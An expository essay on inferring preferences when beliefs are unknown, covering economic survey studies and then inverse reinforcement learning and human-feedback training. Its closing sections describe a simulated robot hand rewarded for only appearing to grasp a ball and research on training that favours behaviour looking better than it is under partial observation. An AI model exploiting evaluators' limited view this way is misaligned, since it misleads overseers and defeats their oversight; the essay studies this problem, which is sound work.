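An Italian household survey asked people for probabilities about their income in the following year. Bonhomme and Denis used 768 households that answered twice, either in 1989 and 1991 or in 1995 and 1998. They compared each household with itself at the two dates, which removes lasting differences in taste. When they left beliefs out, a 10 percent rise in income went with a rise in spending of about 5.7 percent. When they included beliefs, that figure fell to about 4.3 percent, because part of the apparent response to current income was a response to expected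 income. A 10 percent rise in expected income went with a further 2.3 percent rise in spending.

In their version with three types of household, a permanent tax increase of ten percentage points would cut spending by about 8.5 percent. Lower current income accounts for about 6.5 points of this and lower expected future income for the other 2. Without the belief data, the estimated cut is about 7.4 percent whether the tax is temporary or permanent. Households differ widely in their responses. About a fifth would hardly respond to lower current income but would cut spending by about 6 percent because they expected lower income in future.

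These predictions depend on an assumption about how households would revise their expectations, because households reported only what they expected under the existing tax. Bonhomme and Denis assumed that they would lower their expectations by the full amount of the new tax. Koşar and O'Dea (2022), in *Expectations Data in Structural Microeconomic Models*, describe this as a general gap in the literature: unless researchers model how people form expectations, they have to hold expectations fixed when predicting the effects of a new policy. One solution is to also ask people what they would expect under the proposed policy, but such data are still rare.

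Wrong assumptions about how beliefs adjust can lead to large errors in predicting a policy's effects. Bonhomme and Denis simulated an economy in which people base their income forecasts on past experience and adjust them slowly. A permanent 10 percent tax reduced spending by about 6 percent. A researcher who knew everyone's preferences exactly but assumed rational expectations would have predicted a drop of about 9 percent.

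### Asking people what they would do

Researchers can also ask people in surveys how likely they are to make a certain choice, as Juster did with car buyers. The answers combine beliefs and preferences, and people may not do what they say. Méango, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched*, found a use for these answers that does not require them to be accurate.

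Suppose one job-seeker reports a 90 percent chance of accepting a job whatever it pays, and another reports 90 percent if the wage is high and 10 percent if it is low. Even if both are exaggerating, the second cares more about pay. Researchers can use such answers to sort people into types and then study what people of each type actually do.

Méango and colleagues applied this to the Health and Retirement Study. In 2016 interviewers asked some people under 65 how likely they were to be working in two years if their health was good and if it was poor. The 2018 interviews recorded their actual health and whether they were working. According to the stated answers, poor health would raise the chance of being out of work by about 24 percentage points. The effect estimated from actual choices was smaller. That estimate hardly changed when the researchers used the stated answers to adjust for hidden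 differences between people in poor health and others, such as their taste for leisure. They concluded that the gap came mainly from people misjudging or misreporting what they would do.

That conclusion holds only if the answers capture the hidden differences that matter. This is still a weaker assumption than taking the answers at face value, which here would have overstated the effect of poor health.

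### Choices that do not fit the stated beliefs

The standard method takes reported beliefs at face value, and laboratory games provide a direct test of this. A player best-responds if she picks the action that pays her most given what she says the other player will do. In *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008) had people play 14 games with three actions for each player and state their beliefs about their opponents. On average, players failed to best-respond in almost half of the games, compared with two thirds for someone choosing at random.

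In other experiments, people's choices were more often best responses to their reported beliefs. Wolff and Folli (2024), in *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?*, list best-response rates from seven studies, ranging from 52 percent for Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker to 89 percent in a 2013 study by Manski and Claudia Neri. Nyarko and Schotter's rate was 75 percent. The two highest rates come from games with only two actions, where random choice would give 50 percent.

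Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker rejected random mistakes as an explanation for their result. Their players seemed to think more carefully about the opponent's incentives when they stated beliefs than when they chose actions. If so, the players did hold the beliefs they stated, but they based their actions on different ones.

Wolff and Folli suggest that many people have no single probability in mind. A football fan might put his team's chances at 60 percent during an argument and at 33 percent on the way home, without learning anything new. If people come up with a new number each time, their statements and choices will often disagree. In the main experiment, 55 people chose one of four boxes and won €7 if a randomly drawn earlier participant had chosen a different one. Their choices were the best ones given their reported beliefs about 68 percent of the time, and seeing more of the earlier choices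 did not raise that rate on average. In a further experiment, Wolff and Folli asked for the same probabilities again after seven seconds, and people often gave different answers. Less certain people were also less consistent. Some of the mismatch may come from the payment method, though, because Wolff and Folli used the binarized scoring rule, which Danz and colleagues found can lead people to misreport.

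Outside the laboratory, the best evidence comes from investors. Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues (2021), in *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios*, matched 46,419 survey responses from clients of the investment firm Vanguard with the clients' holdings. Investors who expected higher returns held only slightly more of their portfolios in shares. The proportion was 0.7 percentage points higher for each additional percentage point of expected return.

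A standard model by the economist Robert Merton implies a much stronger response. In this model, an investor should hold a proportion of

(expected return on shares − safe return) / (γ × variance of returns)

in shares, where γ measures how much she dislikes risk. The standard deviation of annual returns is about 20 percent, so the variance is 0.04. With γ = 4, an extra point of expected return should raise the proportion by 1/(4 × 0.04) = 6.25 points. To get 0.7 from the formula, γ would have to be about 36, while experiments usually find values between 3 and 10. Investors that cautious would hold hardly any shares at all, and these investors held a lot. Someone who simply combined the reported beliefs with the choices would thus have badly misjudged the investors' preferences.

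Giglio and colleagues considered several reasons for the weak response. One is noise in the reported expectations, which makes any relationship look weaker. The survey measured each investor's expected return twice, once by asking for it directly and once by asking for the probabilities of various ranges of returns. Using both measures to correct for noise raised the estimated response from 0.7 to about 1.2, still far below 6.25.

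Inattention and trading costs also weaken the response. After the correction for noise, the response was 1.6 points among investors who logged in at least seven times a month and 1.0 among those who logged in less than once. It was 1.8 among the most active traders and 0.7 among the least active. The same people responded more in accounts where selling shares did not trigger a tax bill. Changes in belief hardly predicted when investors would trade, but when they did trade, they tended to do so in line with those changes.

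The response was 3.6 points among investors who traded often, logged in often, were extremely confident in their forecasts and held tax-favoured accounts. That would fit Merton's model if γ were about 7, a plausible value. But the margin of error runs from about 1 to 6 points, so the result does not show that these obstacles explain the whole gap. Investors also chose how often to log in and trade, and those who did so often may differ from the rest in other ways.

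Some investors may not be using their forecasts at all. Liu and Palmer found in *Are Stated Expectations Actual Beliefs?* that people's impressions of past house-price growth predicted their property investments even after accounting for their forecasts. Many said they relied more on past returns than on the forecasts they gave in the survey. Yang (2023) proposes a milder explanation in *On the Decision-Relevance of Subjective Beliefs*, that people may hold a belief but be unsure how to act on it.

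Of the possible explanations, inattention and trading costs are the least troubling for Manski's approach, because a researcher can add them to the model and still use the reported beliefs. But they cannot explain the laboratory results, since those players had to choose and could change their minds for free. Unstable beliefs and forecasts that people do not use are more serious problems. A single survey answer is a poor guide to the choice if the belief changes every time someone consults it. And if people choose on some other basis, even an honest answer will mislead the researcher about their preferences.

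### Separating beliefs from preferences without asking

Some researchers avoid these problems by not asking for beliefs, but they need another assumption in place of the report. One option, suggested by the case of Manski's six proposers, is to learn people's preferences from the dictator game, where beliefs do not matter, and then use their ultimatum offers to narrow down their beliefs. This assumes that people have the same preferences in both games. The Dutch results are encouraging, since preferences estimated from one game predicted behaviour in the other fairly well. But Bellemare and colleagues also found that responders had a slightly stronger dislike of having less than the other player than proposers did, so a person's role may affect her preferences.

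Researchers can also study people whose goal is obvious. Anderson and co-authors (2025) treated the payoff as known for professional tennis players, who presumably want to win. If a player serves wide, she probably thinks this gives her a better chance than serving down the middle. The inference would fail if she were also trying to save energy. Few decisions outside sport have such a clear goal. Even when researchers know a person's utility function, her choices can still fit several accounts of what she thinks causes what, according to *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026).

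An, Hu and Xiao (2021) instead restrict how beliefs enter a model of decisions over time. For example, suppose a researcher assumes that a worker's tastes and her beliefs about future pay stay the same as she approaches retirement. She has fewer years of future pay to consider as she ages, so changes in her choices provide evidence about her beliefs. If her beliefs do change with age, the researcher may get both her beliefs and her preferences wrong.

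Economists can also assume a particular theory of attention. In *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026), people weigh the benefit of better information against the effort of getting it. In the simplest version of this model, an economist can infer people's initial beliefs, even mistaken ones, from their choices, but only if the economist knows their whole utility function. Without already knowing the beliefs, the economist can infer only some features of one part of that function.

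## The same problem when machines infer human preferences

Computer scientists also infer preferences from choices, usually because they want a machine to act on them. A machine can learn a task by trial and error if someone first writes a reward function, which scores its actions much as a utility function scores outcomes. But nobody knows quite how to write one for clearing a table or driving considerately. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an algorithm instead takes a record of what people did and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the method in 2000. In the largest published application, researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

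### The softmax rule

In IRL, a person moves through a series of states. In each state s she picks an action a, receives a reward r(s, a) and moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). The value of an action, Q, includes both the reward now and what she expects afterwards:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s′) is the value of the next state, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The discount factor β, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts.

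People do not always pick the action with the highest value, so most IRL algorithms use the softmax rule, which makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/σ). A person with σ close to zero almost always picks the best action, and one with a very large σ picks nearly at random. For two actions, the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities) equal the difference between their values, divided by σ.

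Economists had already used this rule in the 1980s to model decisions over time. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Pranjal Rawat and John Rust show that these economic models are nearly equivalent to a leading form of IRL. The main difference is how the two fields explain the randomness. Economists attribute it to passing tastes that the person knows about and the researcher does not. Computer scientists choose the most random pattern of behaviour that matches the record on average, because it assumes the least.

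The fields also tend to differ in aim, since economists want counterfactual predictions while engineers may only want a machine that imitates people. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, for imitation, it hardly matters whether the inferred preferences are the true ones. Getting the true preferences is very important, however, if the machine is supposed to find out what people want.

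### Rewards that fit equally well

A problem with three states and two actions in each has 6 unknown rewards. The person's beliefs add 12 more unknowns, because for each of the 6 pairs of state and action she has probabilities for three next states, and the third follows from the other two. The discount factor brings the total to 19. Her choices supply only 3 numbers, the probability that she picks the first action in each state.

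Even if the observer knows her beliefs and her discount factor, 6 unknown rewards remain against 3 choice probabilities. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly which reward functions fit. Any two of them differ by what computer scientists call reward shaping:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′) − h(s)

Here h can assign any number to each state. The extra terms reward the person for heading towards a state and penalise her for being there, so they cancel out over time and her behaviour stays the same.

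Suppose a man walks down a corridor to a kitchen every morning, drinks a coffee and leaves. Let β be 0.9, and let h be 10 for the kitchen and 0 elsewhere. The reshaped reward function adds 9 for walking down the corridor and subtracts 10 for being in the kitchen. The penalty comes one step later, so when he sets out it counts as 0.9 × 10 = 9 and cancels the bonus. An observer therefore cannot tell whether he walks for the coffee or loves the corridor and puts up with the kitchen.

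If the kitchen then moves to another floor, the original reward function predicts that he will stop using the corridor. The reshaped one may predict that he will keep walking down it, because it still gives him 9 for the walk and no longer applies the deduction at the end. The algorithm attached the bonus to the walk rather than to arriving in the kitchen, so the bonus did not move with the kitchen.

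Fu and colleagues showed the practical difference in 2018 with a simulated four-legged robot. After they disabled two of its legs, a controller trained to match expert behaviour failed completely. A method that separates the reward from the shaping terms recovered a reward function with which the robot learned to crawl. But the mathematical guarantee for that method holds only when the environment has no randomness and the reward depends only on the state.

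Economists usually deal with the ambiguity by assuming that they know the reward for one action in each state, which leaves 3 unknown rewards and 3 choice probabilities. For instance, in a 2026 study of serial fiction readers, Lee and colleagues set the value of quitting at zero. That seems reasonable, but a wrong assumption of this kind would fit the choices just as well, so researchers could not detect the error from the data.

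### Unknown beliefs

The formula for Q uses the person's own probabilities, which an observer rarely knows. Manski described this problem, and it arises even in a single choice, where reward shaping plays no part.

Suppose a person chooses between two actions, each of which can succeed or fail. Failure is worth nothing to her, and σ is 1. She picks the first action 73 percent of the time, which means log-odds of about 1. She may value success at 2 and believe the first action is 50 percentage points more likely to succeed, since 2 × 0.50 = 1. Or she may value success at 4 and believe the difference is only 25 points, since 4 × 0.25 = 1. Both possibilities predict the same 73 percent, so watching her for longer will not show which is right.

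Now suppose she learns that the true difference is 80 points. If success is worth 2, the log-odds rise to 1.6 and she picks the first action 83 percent of the time. If success is worth 4, the log-odds rise to 3.2 and she picks that action 96 percent of the time.

Some IRL methods are "model-free", which means that they work directly from the recorded moves between states and never estimate the transition probabilities. These methods use what actually happened next in place of what the person expected to happen. As Rawat and Rust point out, this tacitly assumes rational expectations.

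In the example, the record would show the true difference of 80 points. A model-free method would estimate the value of success as 1/0.80 = 1.25, which is too low on either account of the person, and more data would make this estimate more precise without correcting it. The method would also predict that telling her the true difference would change nothing, because it assumes she already knows it. Manski's economist made the same mistake about students who did not know their own returns to college.

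### Unknown planning errors

People also make mistakes in working out how to get what they want. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) considered an observer who knows neither a person's reward function nor how well she pursues it. They use the term "planner" for whatever turns her reward function into behaviour, including her biases and false beliefs.

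Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner (a rule that turns a reward function into behaviour) produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because one such planner produces the behaviour whatever the reward function is. An observer who can predict everything a person will do may therefore still know nothing about what she wants.

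A natural reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function, and argue that three absurd explanations are among the simplest:

- The person wants nothing and would act this way regardless.
- She always does what she most wants at that moment, and what she wants is to do exactly what she does.
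- She always does what she least wants, and what she wants is to do anything else.

Each of these explanations is hardly longer than a description of the behaviour itself, and no explanation can be much shorter than that. A realistic account has to describe her goals and her biases as well, so it will probably be longer. Another account of about the same length explains the same behaviour by assuming that she wants the opposite of everything and that her planner acts against what she wants. The argument is not fully rigorous, since the length of a program depends on the programming language, and a contrived language could make the realistic account the shortest.

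In practice nobody interprets behaviour without assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree on when someone is being irrational, so they must share some assumptions about planners. A machine, they argue, needs such assumptions too and cannot learn them from behaviour alone. Survey answers raise the same problem, because answering a question is also behaviour, and any belief could produce any answer given a suitable planner. Manski's remedy therefore also needs an assumption, that people report roughly what they believe, but this is far weaker than assuming rational expectations.

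Researchers have tried to limit which planners an algorithm may consider. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) did this for people moving around a small grid. Its program inferred people's preferences together with their false beliefs and susceptibility to temptation, and reached conclusions similar to those of human judges. But several sets of preferences could often explain the same few actions.

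In 2019 Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data in a separate step, but ran into serious practical difficulties. In 2021 Chan and colleagues found that a wrong planner can cause large errors in the inferred rewards, but that these errors shrink as the planner becomes more realistic. That is encouraging, although Skalse and Abate think no model of human behaviour will ever be entirely right.

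### Observing more, or claiming less

One remedy is to watch the same person in a different environment. If the kitchen moved, the behavior of the man in the corridor would reveal his reasons. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are enough if their transition probabilities differ sufficiently. The reward functions that fit the person's behavior in both environments then differ only by a constant, which does not affect choices.

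Their proof assumes that the person acts on the true probabilities in both environments. If she does not, a second environment with three states and two actions supplies 3 more choice probabilities but may add 12 more unknown beliefs. The remedy still works if the observer can make sure he knows what she believes. Suppose he tells the person in the earlier example that the true difference is 80 points, and she believes him. If she now picks the first action 96 percent of the time, success is worth 4 to her, and her earlier choices show that she then believed the difference was 25 points. This is possible in an experiment, but not when an algorithm learns from old driving records.

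Another option is to keep every reward function that fits. Most algorithms instead pick one arbitrarily and treat it as the true one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the action whose worst-case loss is smallest. Suppose a machine could raise the person's chance of success by 50 percentage points, but doing so would cause her 1.2 units of harm. If success is worth 2 to her, helping leaves her worse off by 0.2 (0.5 × 2 − 1.2 = −0.2). If success is worth 4, it leaves her better off by 0.8. Under this rule the machine should help, because she could lose at most 0.2 if it helps but could miss out on 0.8 if it does nothing.

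This works well when the set of possible rewards is small. But if the observer knows nothing about the person's beliefs, he can infer from log-odds of 1 only that success is worth at least 1, since the two actions' chances of success cannot differ by more than 100 percentage points. There is no upper limit, because she may think the two actions are almost equally likely to succeed. Even a vague answer from her can make the set small enough to use. If she says the difference is between 20 and 40 points, the value of success must lie between 2.5 and 5.

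People face a similar problem when they try to work out what an AI system believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and correctly predicts the effects of both on its usual patients. Researchers know its goal and want to predict which treatment it would choose for patients whose blood pressure is held fixed by another drug. The choice depends on the system's beliefs about cause and effect, and two causal models that fit the same data favour different treatments. From the data, researchers can conclude only that the system's preference for the second treatment lies between −0.4 and 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1.

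### Evaluators who cannot see everything

Companies train chatbots partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback. Evaluators compare pairs of responses, an algorithm fits a reward function to their choices with the softmax rule, and further training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The standard method assumes that evaluators know what the system did. In an early experiment with a simulated robot hand, evaluators watching on video sometimes approved because they thought the hand had grasped a ball when it was only in front of the ball, so the algorithm rewarded the wrong behaviour.

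*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses evaluators who see only part of what happened and judge it by its expected value, given their beliefs about the rest. If the learning algorithm ignores those beliefs, training can favour behaviour that looks better than it is. Taking them into account helps, but can still leave the evaluator's values ambiguous. Suppose two outcomes always look the same to an evaluator, and she thinks them equally likely. Her choices then depend only on their average value, so values of 10 and 0 fit her choices as well as 5 and 5. Where no such ambiguity remains, Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

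They also ran four tests with simulated evaluators whose beliefs they set. The standard method never found the best behaviour, while a method that used the evaluators' beliefs found it in three tests. They attributed one of these successes to luck, because their theory implied that the evaluator's choices were not enough to identify the best behaviour.

Real evaluators do not hold a probability for every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore describe beliefs in terms of features, such as whether the hand has grasped the ball. If the algorithm is given the evaluator's belief that the hand grasped the ball, it can attribute her approval to grasping. Evaluators must see a wide enough variety of cases for the ambiguity to disappear, though they need not judge every case correctly. In particular, they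 must at least sometimes notice each kind of fault that can occur.

Lang and Forré suggest estimating evaluators' beliefs with another AI model, either one told to think like a typical human evaluator or an earlier, less capable version that might miss the same things. They have not tested this, and it would replace the assumption that evaluators see everything with the assumption that a model can reproduce their mistakes. For the robot hand, it would be simpler to ask evaluators how likely they think it is that the hand is holding the ball.

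This is what Manski would recommend, but the research on IRL and human feedback seems to have independently reached a problem with the same structure as his. Rawat and Rust do not cite him, and neither of the papers on evaluators' beliefs mentions him among related work. Bellot and colleagues do cite him, for his work on bounding causal effects and on utility with a random element.

### What a machine could ask

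Some robots already ask questions when behaviour is ambiguous. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a person shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee across a table, passing a laptop at a different distance each time. She may not care about the laptop, or she may have been concentrating on the cup. In the paper's model, behaviour depends on how much she cares about a feature multiplied by how much attention she pays to it, so a low value of either produces the same behaviour. Probability and utility combine in the same way in the case of the wife with the paralysed husband.

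The robot measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations and compares this with simulations in which the demonstrator does or does not attend to it. It then names the features it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations with those in mind. In simulation and with a real robot arm, this method recovered people's preferences better than asking random questions or none. But the robot asks for more behaviour rather than for probabilities, so if the person wrongly thinks the cup has a lid, her new demonstrations will reflect the same mistake.

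Asking the person about probabilities could reveal that mistake, even if her answer were inexact. Suppose the person in the two-action example believes that the actions' chances of success differ by 25 percentage points but says 30. The observer will infer that success is worth about 3.3 and predict that she will choose the first action 94 percent of the time once she learns the truth, close to the correct figure of 96 percent.

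Asking about every belief soon becomes impractical, because the number of beliefs grows roughly with the square of the number of states. With two actions, 3 states require 12 probabilities, 10 states require 180, and 100 states require 19,800. A machine would have to ask about the few events that matter most to the choice and make assumptions about the rest. Even if it learned all 12 beliefs in the three-state problem, it would still have to infer 6 rewards and a discount factor from 3 choice probabilities, so it would also need a known reward or a second environment.
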